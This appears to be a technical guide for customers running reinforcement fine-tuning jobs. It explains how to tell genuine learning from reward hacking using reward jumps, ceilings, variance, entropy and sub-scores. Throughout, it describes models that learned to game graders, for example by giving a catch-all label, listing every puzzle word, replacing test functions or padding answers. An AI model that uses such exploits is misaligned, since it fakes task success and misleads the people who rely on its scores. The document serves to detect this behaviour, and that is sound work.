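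The trained model's results on problems outside the training set are evidence that this second jump was a skill. Training had never combined any of the six kinds of problem, yet the model solved 60 to 70% of some problems that combined two of them. The untrained model had solved almost none. A trick that depended on the training problems would be unlikely to carry over like this. From the training curve alone, Sun and colleagues' jump looks much like the one on the Connections puzzle, with a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

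Reward can jump because the prompts got easier, even if the model has not changed. Replacing eight hard prompts that average 0.2 with eight easy ones that average 0.9 raises the mean reward of a 32-prompt batch by 0.175. This is especially likely when the customer has sorted the dataset by difficulty and the service does not shuffle it. A lasting jump at the same point in every pass through the data suggests this cause.

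Changes in the grader have similar effects. Suppose valid answers average 0.6, but the grader times out on a fifth of them and scores those 0. The mean is then 0.48, and it returns to 0.6 as soon as someone fixes the timeouts. The grader's error counts and response times should change at the same step. Grader errors can also raise the reward. Li and colleagues occasionally saw large speedups that were due to disturbances on the GPU. They remeasured any speedup of more than three times, or more than twice the previous record, on another GPU of the same type, and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. The equivalent check for a model grader, or any other noisy grader, is to grade the same answers again.

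### Is the jump larger than the noise?

Before looking for a cause, it is worth checking that there is something to explain. Suppose a step uses 32 prompts and the average scores of different prompts have a standard deviation of 0.35. The mean for that step then has a standard error of 0.35/√32, or about 0.06. For the difference between two steps with different prompts it is

`√2 × 0.35/√32 ≈ 0.09`

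A rise of 0.15 from one step to the next is only about 1.7 standard errors. If the model were learning nothing, a rise at least this large would occur in about 4% of comparisons. A run of 100 steps has 99 pairs of neighbouring steps, so there would be about four such rises, and the steepest one is likely to be noise.

Real jumps usually last, so averaging the reward over several steps helps distinguish them from noise. With five steps on either side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages falls to about 0.04, so a lasting rise of 0.15 is nearly four standard errors. This slightly overstates the evidence if the customer chose the dividing point because the curve seemed to jump there.

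Comparing the same prompts before and after the jump is even better, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel. Suppose the rewards for each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the model answers each prompt eight times before the jump and eight times after. The standard error of the change on 32 fixed prompts is less than 0.03. Comparing the same prompts requires either a dataset small enough for prompts to recur within a few steps or saved checkpoints from both sides of the jump.

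### Splitting the jump by prompt and difficulty

The same paired data can also show which prompts improved. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, the grader gives 0 or 1, and the average reward jumps from 25% to 45%. The table compares three possible causes that would each produce exactly this jump.

| Prompts | Before | Exploit appears in 27% of answers | Skill multiplies the odds of success by 3.2 | Format improves, reward × 1.8 |
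|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 63% | 76% | 90% |
| Medium | 20% | 41% | 44% | 36% |
| Hard | 5% | 30% | 14% | 9% |
| Average | 25% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If the model uses an exploit in a share q of its answers, whatever the prompt, then a success rate of s becomes

`s + q(1 − s)`

The exploit closes the same fraction of the gap to full marks in every group of prompts, here 27%, so it adds the most points on hard prompts, which start furthest from full marks. The skill closes 52% of the gap on easy prompts, 31% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. Better formatting multiplies the reward by the same factor everywhere, so it does almost nothing for prompts the model can't solve. A jump in which hard prompts rise together with easy ones, or overtake them, therefore points to an exploit.

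In the bouncing-ball experiment, real learning produced larger gains on easier problems, as expected. After the jump, Sun and colleagues tested the model on new problems at four levels of difficulty, almost none of which it could solve before training. It solved 70 to 85% at the basic level, 50 to 75% at the next, 15 to 50% at the third, and less than 10% at the hardest. Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that models learn easy problems first, but it assumes that a wrong chain of steps almost never leads to the right final answer, so it describes learning when there is no exploit to find.

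There is less evidence for the exploit column. The GRPO arithmetic and the experience reported in *Kevin* suggest that exploits do especially well on hard prompts. If so, reward on those prompts would rise even more than the table shows. But Deng and colleagues found that some prompts contribute far more to exploitation than others, so q probably varies between prompts. An exploit may work only on prompts with a certain feature, such as a particular answer type. Reward should then rise sharply on those prompts and not on the others, regardless of difficulty. Before averaging prompts into groups, it is therefore worth listing the ones that gained most and looking for what they have in common.

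If a customer sorts prompts by their scores just before the jump and then measures the gain from those same scores, the hard group will seem to improve even if nothing has changed. A prompt with a true success rate of 30% has a 24% chance of failing four times out of four. It then looks impossible, but it scores 30% on average the next time it is measured. This false gain looks like the effect of an exploit. The customer can avoid it by ranking the prompts with one set of answers, for instance from the untrained model, and measuring the gain with others. Thirty hard prompts with eight answers each give a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 30% from 14%. A validation set of 20 prompts, split three ways, would be too small for this.

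Graded scores make the pattern harder to interpret. In the medical example, padding added part of a point to answers that were already partly right, so the gains need not have followed the formula for an exploit that earns full marks. The split is also uninformative when all the prompts depend on the same skill. In Sun and colleagues' invented-language puzzles, the model solved nearly all of them once it had found the key strategy, so scores on any harder puzzles must have risen along with scores on the easier ones. For a dataset that narrow, the customer has to read answers from before and after the jump. On the Connections puzzle, a single answer would have been enough to show the exploit, since it listed all 16 words in each of the four groups.

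## Reward that settles near the grader's maximum

The height at which a reward curve levels off can help show whether the model has learned the task or an exploit. The flattening itself doesn't, because every reward curve levels off eventually. Reference answers contain mistakes and graders reject some correct answers, so even a model that does the task perfectly loses points. An exploit such as the label "yes, no, needs review" gets full marks even where the reference is wrong. A reward higher than a model could earn by doing the task perfectly therefore needs another explanation.

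### A ceiling for honest answers

Take a grader that compares each answer with a reference and gives 0 or 1. Let e be the share of prompts whose reference is wrong. Let f be the share of correct answers that the grader rejects even though the reference is right, for instance because of unusual wording. A model that answers every question correctly fails wherever the reference is wrong. On the other prompts it passes 1 − f of the time, so its average reward is

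`(1 − e)(1 − f)`

With e = 0.06 and f = 0.04, this is 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.90. If the validation reward settles at 0.98, the model is earning about 0.08 more than correct answers would.

This bound is slightly too strict, because an honest model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference. If it matches a fifth of the wrong references, the ceiling rises from 0.90 to 0.91. The correction is larger when the mistakes follow a pattern. If the person wrongly labels every question about encryption `yes`, the model can learn to do the same and beat the ceiling, even on unseen prompts. This isn't an exploit in the usual sense, but the customer would still want to know about it.

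Training can also reduce f, so wrong references are the firmer part of the bound. If f fell to zero, the ceiling in the example would be 0.94. In OpenAI's medical example, the answer "gallstone ileus" scored only 0.82 because the reference spelled it "gall stone ileus". A model that learns the references' spelling habits raises its reward without exploiting the grader. It is therefore best to measure f on the trained model's answers.

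Scores on small validation sets can exceed the ceiling by luck. If each answer has a 90% chance of passing, a set of 20 prompts has about a 12% chance of a perfect score. With 100 prompts, the chance of 98 or more passes is about 0.2%.

### Estimating the ceiling from an audit

An expert estimates e by checking a random sample of references. Checking only the prompts the model got wrong would exaggerate e, because wrong references are concentrated there. To estimate f, the expert judges a random sample of answers without seeing their scores. The customer then excludes prompts with wrong references and counts how many of the remaining correct answers the grader rejected.

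Suppose the expert finds 6 wrong references in 100, and the grader rejects 4 of 100 correct answers. The estimated ceiling is 0.90, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 12% for the wrong-reference rate e and from 2% to 10% for the false-rejection rate f. The low ends of both intervals give a ceiling of about 0.96. A validation reward of 0.98 exceeds that ceiling, while the model could reach 0.94 without exploiting the grader. With samples of 30 and similar error rates, the ceiling calculated from the low ends rises to about 0.98, so an audit that small is of little use here.

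If the grader gives partial credit, the bound becomes

`(1 − e)c + ew`

where c is the average score of a correct answer against a right reference and w its average score against a wrong one. OpenAI's first medical grader, which compared strings, took at least 0.15 off any correct answer that did not match the reference exactly. It also gave "amygdala" 0.18 when the reference was "hippocampus", and "hypopituitarism" 0.48 when it was "pituitary adenoma", so a correct answer can earn something even against a wrong reference. With c = 0.90, w = 0.30 and e = 0.06, the ceiling is 0.86. The real value of e in that project is unknown, because OpenAI took the dataset's reference answers on trust.

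The customer can estimate the ceiling directly, without estimating the terms separately. An expert corrects the model's answers to a random sample of prompts, changing as little of the wording as possible, and the customer runs the grader on the corrected answers. Their average score, including partial credit, is the estimate. For a hundred answers averaging 0.90, the standard error is about 0.03.

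Some tasks have no single right answer. OpenAI recommends checking whether qualified experts reach the same answers when they work independently from the same information as the model. If two experts agree on only 85% of questions and one of them writes the references, a model as good as the other would match those references about 85% of the time. A reward of 0.98 would then be suspicious, even though none of the references is plainly wrong.

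A model that isn't exploiting the grader should usually fail on prompts where an audit found the reference to be wrong. If the trained model passes most of them, those answers are the ones to read first. A customer can also plant a few absurd references in the validation set. No honest answer would match them, but an exploit that works regardless of the reference would still pass.

### Wrong references in the training data

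The ceiling holds only for prompts that the model has not trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.70, but the dataset's reference answer was 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of samples and 12.8 in 6%. Its training accuracy still approached 100% within 100 steps, so it had learned to give the wrong answer.

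Wang and colleagues also changed the reference to 4, an answer much further from the truth that the model still gave occasionally, and the model learned that too. It did not learn an arbitrary large number that it never produced. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) draws the same distinction for whole datasets, calling wrong labels "active" if the model can produce them and "inactive" if it can't. After enough passes through the data, only the inactive labels still lower the training reward.

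In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the references in a set of 2,048 problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so every wrong label rewarded an answer the model already gave. For a Llama model learning maths, the training reward curve was nearly the same whether none or 90% of the references were wrong, so a high training reward is poor evidence that the references are right. Other models usually earned less training reward as the share of wrong references grew.

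The evidence is mixed on how much wrong references damage the model. Rahman and colleagues saw little effect on test performance in most settings when up to 30% of references were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20 to 30% and no safe level.

### Harmless reasons for a high plateau

On an easy task with computed reference answers, such as arithmetic, e and f are both close to zero and an honest model can reach nearly full marks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls a run a success if it climbs and levels off at "a sensible accuracy". The model has got as much as it can from the task, and changing the training settings to improve it further usually just adds noise. The customer can use the ceiling to decide what accuracy is sensible.

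A lenient grader can raise the reward plateau without doing harm. Suppose the correct answer is 12.7 but the dataset mistakenly lists 12.8. A grader that accepts numbers within 1% of the reference will still pass the correct answer. An audit should therefore count a reference as wrong only if it would make the grader fail a correct answer. Leniency becomes a problem when the grader also passes answers that the customer would reject and that the model can learn to produce reliably.

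The third benign cause is a small dataset. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and Microsoft (2026), in an update on its Foundry platform, suggests 10 to 100. With 50 prompts and 32 per step, the model sees each prompt 64 times in 100 steps, so it has many chances to memorise the answers. The effect also appears with larger datasets. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that made 20 passes through a standard set of maths problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 72%. The customer should therefore compare the level where the training reward settles with the validation reward.

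### Training on a single example

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how little training data a model needs. They copied one problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight answers to each copy. Training on their best single example raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on 1,209 problems did.

Test performance also kept rising after training accuracy saturated. On the sail problem, training accuracy saturated before step 100, but the average score on six maths benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a second example, training accuracy saturated about as early, and the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

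This is surprising, because a group of answers that all earn full marks gives GRPO no training signal. Wang and colleagues point to a bonus for varied output in their training objective, which kept the model making occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 answers in a step are wrong. If only one answer in a group of eight is wrong, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, so it still changes the model noticeably. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150.

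Much of the total gain probably came from better formatting. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer the grader could parse, right or wrong, it reached 65% on MATH-500.

Later studies found limits to this result. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on one example works only if the model is already well suited to the task. On unfamiliar puzzles, models quickly learned the example and improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on others. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight randomly chosen problems and defined saturation as the first step at which the reward reached 99% of its highest value in the run. Test scores rose by as much as 32 points before saturation. The further gain after saturation was below 4 points in 22 of the 24 comparisons in their main results. Large improvements after saturation seem uncommon.

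Rahman and colleagues also found that models that saturated faster improved less on the tests. On the eight maths problems, a Llama model saturated at step 55 and improved much less than a maths-trained Qwen model, which took 302 steps. They asked another language model to judge whether the reasoning in each correct answer supported its conclusion, and Llama's reasoning on maths often did not. Reading the reasoning can therefore help identify memorised answers, if the service shows it. The speed comparison covers too few models to set a threshold for other jobs.

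### Full marks from the first step

If nearly every answer passes at the first step, training has not had time to teach the model an exploit. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a set of instructions for AI assistants that run training jobs on Microsoft's platform, says this can happen because the task is too easy for the base model, the grader is too lenient, or a bug makes the grader return a default score. The instructions describe a 100% pass rate from the start as "no learning signal" and treat a task as too easy if the base model passes more than 90% of the time. They recommend aiming for a failure rate of 30 to 50%.

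Problems that a model appears to have fully solved can still provide a little learning signal. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models only on maths problems that the base model had solved eight times out of eight. Standard GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for the smaller model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the larger one. Some signal remains because a model can solve a problem eight times in a row without solving it reliably. A model that succeeds 95% of the time gets eight out of eight in two thirds of cases. The gains were larger when Yang and colleagues added deliberately wrong answers to each group.

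To tell whether the task is easy or the grader is faulty, a customer can grade each answer against the reference for a different prompt. Almost all free-text answers should fail this test. If most still pass, the grader is too lenient or broken.

A run that climbs from 0.50 to 0.98 is a different case. The grader clearly distinguishes between answers, which rules out a constant default score, and training has changed what the model does. The ceiling is now relevant to whether the model learned the task or an exploit. Swapping the references helps here too. The security questionnaire has only three labels, so many honest answers would pass by chance after the swap, but "yes, no, needs review" would pass every time. To know which case applies, the customer needs the untrained model's score, which Microsoft recommends measuring on 10 to 100 examples before training.

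### Exploits that level off lower

A model can be exploiting its grader even if its reward plateaus below the maximum. In the security questionnaire, a model that always gives the catch-all label and a worthless explanation settles at a reward of 0.50. Padded answers could score at most 0.85 under OpenAI's string grader. One search agent, discussed later with multi-graders, was exploiting its grader at a reward of about 0.50.

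An exploit may also work on only some prompts. If it earns full marks on 30% of them and the model honestly solves 40% of the rest, the average reward is 0.58, which looks like mediocre but honest performance.

Even when an exploit works everywhere, reward can stay below the ceiling if the model uses the exploit only part of the time. With the same e and f as before, a model that can honestly solve 70% of prompts gets a reward of about 0.63 without the exploit. It would have to use the exploit in almost three quarters of its answers to reach 0.90. In Moya and colleagues' example, where 40% of the accepted answers were hacks, the reward was only 0.80. Checking for reward near the ceiling therefore detects an exploit only when the model relies on it heavily or is already close to perfect without it.

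### What a saturated reward hides

Once the reward reaches its maximum, it can no longer reflect changes in quality. Wang and colleagues' model kept getting better at maths while its answers to the training problem got worse. By step 1,860 it was mixing the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, and the grader, which checked only the final answer, still gave it full marks. Its answers to test problems remained readable. A customer who needed readable explanations would have had to read the answers to find out whether they were getting better or worse.

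A model can also switch from correct answers to an exploit without any change in reward, since both earn full marks. Microsoft says that one sign of reward hacking is evaluation scores improving while visible quality declines, but at saturation the scores have no room to improve. Measures that compare the reward's rate of increase with that of a second score fail for the same reason.

Saturation also makes it harder to choose a checkpoint. At a true pass rate of 98%, the validation reward on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, so chance largely determines which checkpoints from the plateau it keeps. It is more informative to pause the job when the reward levels off and compare that snapshot's answers with the final model's.

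## Shrinking variance across samples

When nearly every answer earns the maximum reward, the rewards for any one prompt barely differ, so a plateau near the grader's maximum always comes with shrinking variance. The shrinkage alone doesn't establish exploitation, however suspicious it looks, because a model that has learned the right answer will repeat it, just as a model that has found a winning formula will. It also matters which quantity has shrunk, since researchers use words like "collapse" for at least four different ones.

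### Four quantities

Within-group variance and the share of zero-variance groups come from the grader's scores alone, and policy entropy comes from the model's next-token probabilities. Similarity across prompts measures whether the model gives much the same answer to different prompts.

These quantities can move independently. Suppose only the label counts in the security questionnaire, and the model labels every question "yes, no, needs review" but words its explanation differently each time. Every answer earns 1 under the loose label check, so within-group variance is zero and every group is a zero-variance group. Entropy may still be high because the explanations vary. A model that reads the policy correctly and words its explanations freely can have the same three values, but its labels change from question to question. A broken grader that fails every answer also produces zero variance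 in every group, without any change in the model.

The terminology is also inconsistent. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that "entropy collapse" occurs when all the answers to a prompt are equally good, which describes a zero-variance group. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, treats falling entropy and zero-variance groups as separate problems with separate remedies.

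### Reward variance and the success rate

If a binary grader passes a share p of the model's answers to a prompt, the variance of their rewards is

`p(1 − p)`

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. The chance that G independent answers all earn the same reward is

`p^G + (1 − p)^G`

| Success rate p | Variance | Zero-variance groups, G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
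| 50% | 0.25 | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Every successful run with a binary grader therefore ends with low variance and many zero-variance groups. The formulas are symmetric, so a prompt with a 5% success rate has the same values as one with 95%. If the success rate on every prompt climbs from 10% to 90%, the variance starts at 0.09, peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%, and returns to 0.09. The table also shows why customers shouldn't compare jobs with different group sizes. At a 90% success rate, two thirds of groups have zero variance with 4 answers per prompt, but fewer than a fifth do with 16.

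A similar limit applies to graded scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of rewards with an average of m is at most m(1 − m), and it equals that only if every score is 0 or 1. When the average is 0.98, the standard deviation is at most 0.14, so low variance near the top of the scale adds no information beyond the average.

*DAPO* reports that the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on maths. These prompts no longer contributed to the updates, so *DAPO* samples extra prompts and discards every group of answers that is entirely right or entirely wrong. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score on a competition exam from 42 to 50. A filter like this removes all zero-variance groups from the final batch, so a customer who wants to track them has to count them before the filter.

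Variance is more informative in the middle of a run, where an average reward of 0.5 can go with a within-group variance of anything from 0 to 0.25. With a binary grader and an overall average of m,

`average within-group variance = m(1 − m) − variance of the prompts' success rates`

The within-group variance thus shows how unevenly the model's success is spread over the prompts.

An exploit can make that spread more even. In the earlier example, average reward jumped from 25% to 45% on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, and the possible causes were an exploit, a skill and better formatting. Within-group variance is 0.15 before the jump. Afterwards it is 0.23 with an exploit that the model uses in 27% of its answers, 0.18 with a skill, and 0.13 with better formatting. The exploit raises variance most because it brings the average reward on hard prompts closer to that on easy ones.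 In this example, variance peaks when the model uses the exploit in about 37% of its answers, and it falls below its original level only when the share reaches about three quarters. A customer who waits for variance to shrink will therefore notice this kind of exploit late. An exploit that works every time but only on certain prompts lowers variance instead, because it pushes the average reward on those prompts straight to 100%.

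### Reward spread, entropy and KL in the GSM8K runs

Ghosh and colleagues logged most of these quantities in the grade-school maths runs they used to fit their three-phase reward law. Early in training, the spread of rewards within groups was stable and almost every prompt gave a learning signal. Later the spread drifted and the share of zero-variance groups grew, most clearly for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was producing a narrower range of answers per prompt. But their grader was binary, so a rising success rate would produce the same changes. The reward spread depends only on how often the model succeeds on each prompt, not on how many forms its successful answers take.

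They also divided the reward variance by the group size and expected the curves for groups of 4 and 16 to coincide. When the curves didn't, they concluded that the variance itself depends on group size. That doesn't follow, because equal variances divided by 4 and by 16 would give curves a factor of four apart.

In every run, entropy fell and KL divergence rose. KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Ghosh and colleagues consider rising KL harmless if entropy stays stable, because the model has changed its behaviour without narrowing it. Rising KL with falling entropy indicates that the model is concentrating on a few answers. This pattern was strongest in the DeepSeek chat model, intermediate in a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and weakest in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

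The two models that concentrated more were also the two in which they suspected reward hacking, though only with groups of 4. With three models, this could easily be a coincidence. There is also a reason to expect KL to be a poor guide to exploitation. Suppose training does nothing except remove the answers that earn no reward and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. If the model originally earned reward with probability p, the KL divergence is then

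`−ln p`

per answer, which is the smallest value compatible with a 100% success rate. It is 4.6 for a behaviour that started at 1% and 0.7 for one that started at 50%, whether that behaviour is a skill or an exploit.

Ghosh and colleagues consider a fall in entropy worse before the reward saturates than after. Their equation describes the whole model by its expected reward. If entropy falls while the expected reward is still changing, that single number may no longer summarize the model adequately, and the equation may stop describing the run. If entropy falls after the reward has levelled off, the equation has already covered the period in which the reward changed. Their claim is about when the equation is valid, not whether the model is exploiting the grader. As a test for exploitation, it would give constant false alarms, because entropy usually falls while the model is still improving.

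### Entropy in ordinary training

The broadest evidence for this comes from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The project trained eleven open models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain on validation problems. The relation between the validation score R and the entropy H closely followed

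`R = −a·e^H + b`

where a and b are fitted constants. The score can rise only as far as b − a, which it reaches when no entropy is left. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the formula predicted the scores of the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

Other projects report the same pattern. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the model lost most of its entropy by about step 175 of GRPO training, and its test score levelled off at about the same time. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes an early drop in entropy, followed by a decline towards zero, as a common problem. The concern in both papers is that a model with little entropy stops discovering better solutions, rather than that it exploits the grader. *DAPO* reports some groups of nearly identical answers in its first GRPO run,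 and that model scored only 30 on the competition exam.

Entropy falls in ordinary training because of how policy-gradient updates work. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is proportional to

`−Cov(log π(y), A(y))`

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y and A(y) is that answer's advantage. If the answers the model already favours tend to earn more than the others, the covariance is positive, training makes them still more likely, and entropy falls. That is the normal situation once a model is reasonably good at its task. Cui and colleagues' summary for the verl training library (2025) reports that the covariance stayed positive in their runs.

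When a rare answer earns a high reward, entropy rises instead. Suppose the model chooses between two ways of answering. The entropy of that choice is 0.06 when one way has a probability of 1%, 0.69 when both have 50%, and 0.06 again when the first reaches 99%. An exploit that starts at 1% and takes over would therefore raise the entropy and then lower it, as would a correct method that starts at 1%.

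Entropy also depends on training settings unrelated to the grader. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a reward decided by coin toss, so there was no task to learn and no exploit to find. Entropy fell steadily when they used the standard clipping limit on the size of updates, and rose when they removed it. *DAPO* suggests a possible reason, which is that clipping leaves rare tokens less room to grow. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can go almost to certainty. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy higher.

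In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a higher upper limit prevents the fall in entropy. They also showed that a model can improve without losing entropy. With a bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops below its starting level, accuracy on a competition exam rose further than without it. Across their training runs on maths, the correlation between entropy and average test score ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following one. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) similarly finds, from theory, no direct link between changes in entropy and performance.

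Jin and colleagues also found that less diverse training data and smaller datasets led to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems did roughly as well on tests as one trained on 17,000. Customers running hosted jobs often train on a few hundred prompts or fewer, so they should expect a marked fall in entropy even when nothing is wrong. When Jin and colleagues had the model make more updates from each batch of answers, entropy fell faster and the training reward was higher, but average scores on the maths tests improved by less than one point. On a dashboard this would look much like exploitation, although they attribute it to overfitting.

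### Comparing answers to different prompts

As a model learns a task, its answers to the same prompt become more alike, but its answers to prompts with different correct answers should stay different. An exploit that works regardless of the prompt makes the answers to different prompts more alike too. Falling reward variance is therefore much stronger evidence of exploitation when it falls because the model has started giving the same answer to different prompts.

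Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, provide a way to measure this. They split the total variety of a model's reasoning into two parts:

`H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)`

X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. Policy entropy measures H(Z | X), the variety among responses to the same prompt. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. A model can have high entropy and almost no mutual information if it chooses at random among stock phrases that would suit any prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse.

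They estimate the mutual information with a matching test. For each piece of reasoning in a batch, they calculate the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch, and check whether the true prompt gives the highest probability. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the test succeeds only by chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, web shopping and maths. Matching accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, their best estimate of mutual information had only a modest correlation with final performance, 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

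Low reward variance can itself cause template collapse. When the answers to a prompt earn similar rewards, the task contributes little to the update. The penalty for drifting from the starting model and the entropy bonus stay at full strength and act the same way on every prompt. To test this explanation, Wang, Gui and colleagues divided prompts into quarters by within-group variance and trained a separate model on each. Performance and mutual information declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. A model can therefore begin to ignore its prompts even when the grader has no flaw, but its task performance then suffers. Similar reasoning across prompts is a sign of exploitation only if the reward is also high.

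A shared style is not enough to show exploitation either. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) also trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The model wrote Python code in its reasoning on 65% of problems before training and on more than 90% afterwards, regardless of the quality of the reward. The answers became more alike in form even though random rewards did not favour that form. Within-group reward variance would not have revealed this change, because a coin-toss reward has a variance of 0.25 even if all the answers are identical.

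Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three possible explanations: clipping that amplifies the model's existing habits, test problems the model had already seen, and the strength of the model before training. The effect appears in more than one family of models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of a version of the open model OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training prompts had random tokens in place of questions after an ordinary maths instruction. Comparing only the part of the output that should depend on the prompt, such as the label or the final answer, is therefore better than comparing the whole text.

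The comparison also misses some exploits. The model that cheated at the Connections puzzle listed each puzzle's 16 words, so its answers to different puzzles looked different, and the matching test would have linked each one to the right puzzle. The programs in which coding models replaced `run_tests()` otherwise varied with the problem. To catch exploits like these, a customer can remove any text that an answer copies from the prompt, then look for fragments that have become much more common since training began. Some of these fragments will be harmless formatting, so someone has to read them.

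A model can exploit some graders by making its answers within a group agree. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes GRPO training without reference answers, in which the majority answer in each group serves as the reference. The model can earn full marks by always giving the same answer to a prompt, right or wrong. Its performance improved at first and then fell sharply, and the majority answers had been getting less accurate before the fall. Answers to different prompts can still differ from one another, and detecting the problem requires some prompts with known answers.

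### When uniform answers are correct

On a classification task with few possible labels, even a perfect model gives many prompts the same answer. Suppose the correct labels in the security questionnaire are `yes` for 60% of questions, `no` for 30% and `needs review` for 10%. Two questions picked at random have the same correct label with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. The table compares three models and counts only the reward for the label.

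| Model's behaviour | Two answers to one prompt match | Answers to two prompts match | Reward, exact check | Reward, loose check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy correctly | 100% | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always answers "yes, no, needs review" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

Within-group variance is zero in every row, so it can't distinguish these models. The match rate across prompts separates the correct model from the other two if the customer compares it with the match rate among the reference labels rather than zero. Also checking the reward identifies the exploit, because a model that always gives the same answer can't earn more than the share of prompts for which that answer is correct without exploiting the grader.

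The same reasoning gives a limit for models that are only partly uniform. Let s be the share of prompts on which the model gives its most common answer, and r the share on which that answer is the reference. If s is larger than r, the model must disagree with the reference on at least s − r of the prompts, so a grader that passes only matching answers can't award more than

`1 − (s − r)`

If the model answers "yes" to 80% of the questions, the limit is 0.80. A reward of 0.95 would mean the grader is passing answers that don't match the reference on at least 15% of prompts. These may be exploits or good answers that the references don't cover, but the customer now knows which answers to read. The calculation needs only the answers and the references. When almost every prompt has its own correct answer, r is close to zero, so a model that gives every article the same headline, as OpenPipe's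 did, would have a limit near zero.

The limit is of little use when one label dominates. In a fraud dataset where 95% of the cases are legitimate, a model that always answers "legitimate" earns 0.95 from a sound grader. Its answers match across prompts 100% of the time, compared with about 90% for the correct labels. To find out whether a model is using its prompts, the customer has to test it separately on fraudulent cases, because a model that always answers "legitimate" will get all of them wrong. A random validation set of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no fraud, so it is better to deliberately collect a few dozen fraudulent cases.

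If every prompt in the dataset has the same correct answer, the customer can edit some prompts so that the answer changes. In the questionnaire, the customer could replace the policy sentence that establishes a dedicated security team with one stating that the firm has none. A model that reads the policy should switch from "yes" to "no", while a model that relies on a fixed answer will still answer "yes".

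## Sub-scores that move apart in a weighted multi-grader

A multi-grader lets a customer see which part of the reward is rising. OpenAI plots the average of each sub-score in a separate graph below the total, and suggests using these graphs to spot a model that is "overfitting to one grader or another". But sub-scores of different difficulty move apart even when nothing is wrong, because training does not improve them equally.

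### How much each sub-score drives training

A weighted multi-grader computes

`R = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + …`

where g_k is a sub-score and w_k its weight. In OpenAI's security questionnaire the formula is `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`, and `compliant` is the label check. The weight limits how much a sub-score can add to the reward. GRPO, however, learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a sub-score that is the same for all of them has no influence, however large its weight. A better measure of influence is the sub-score's share of the reward's within-group variance:

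`share_k = w_k Cov(g_k, R) / Var(R)`

The shares add up to 1. When the sub-scores are independent, each share is simply `w_k² Var(g_k) / Var(R)`.
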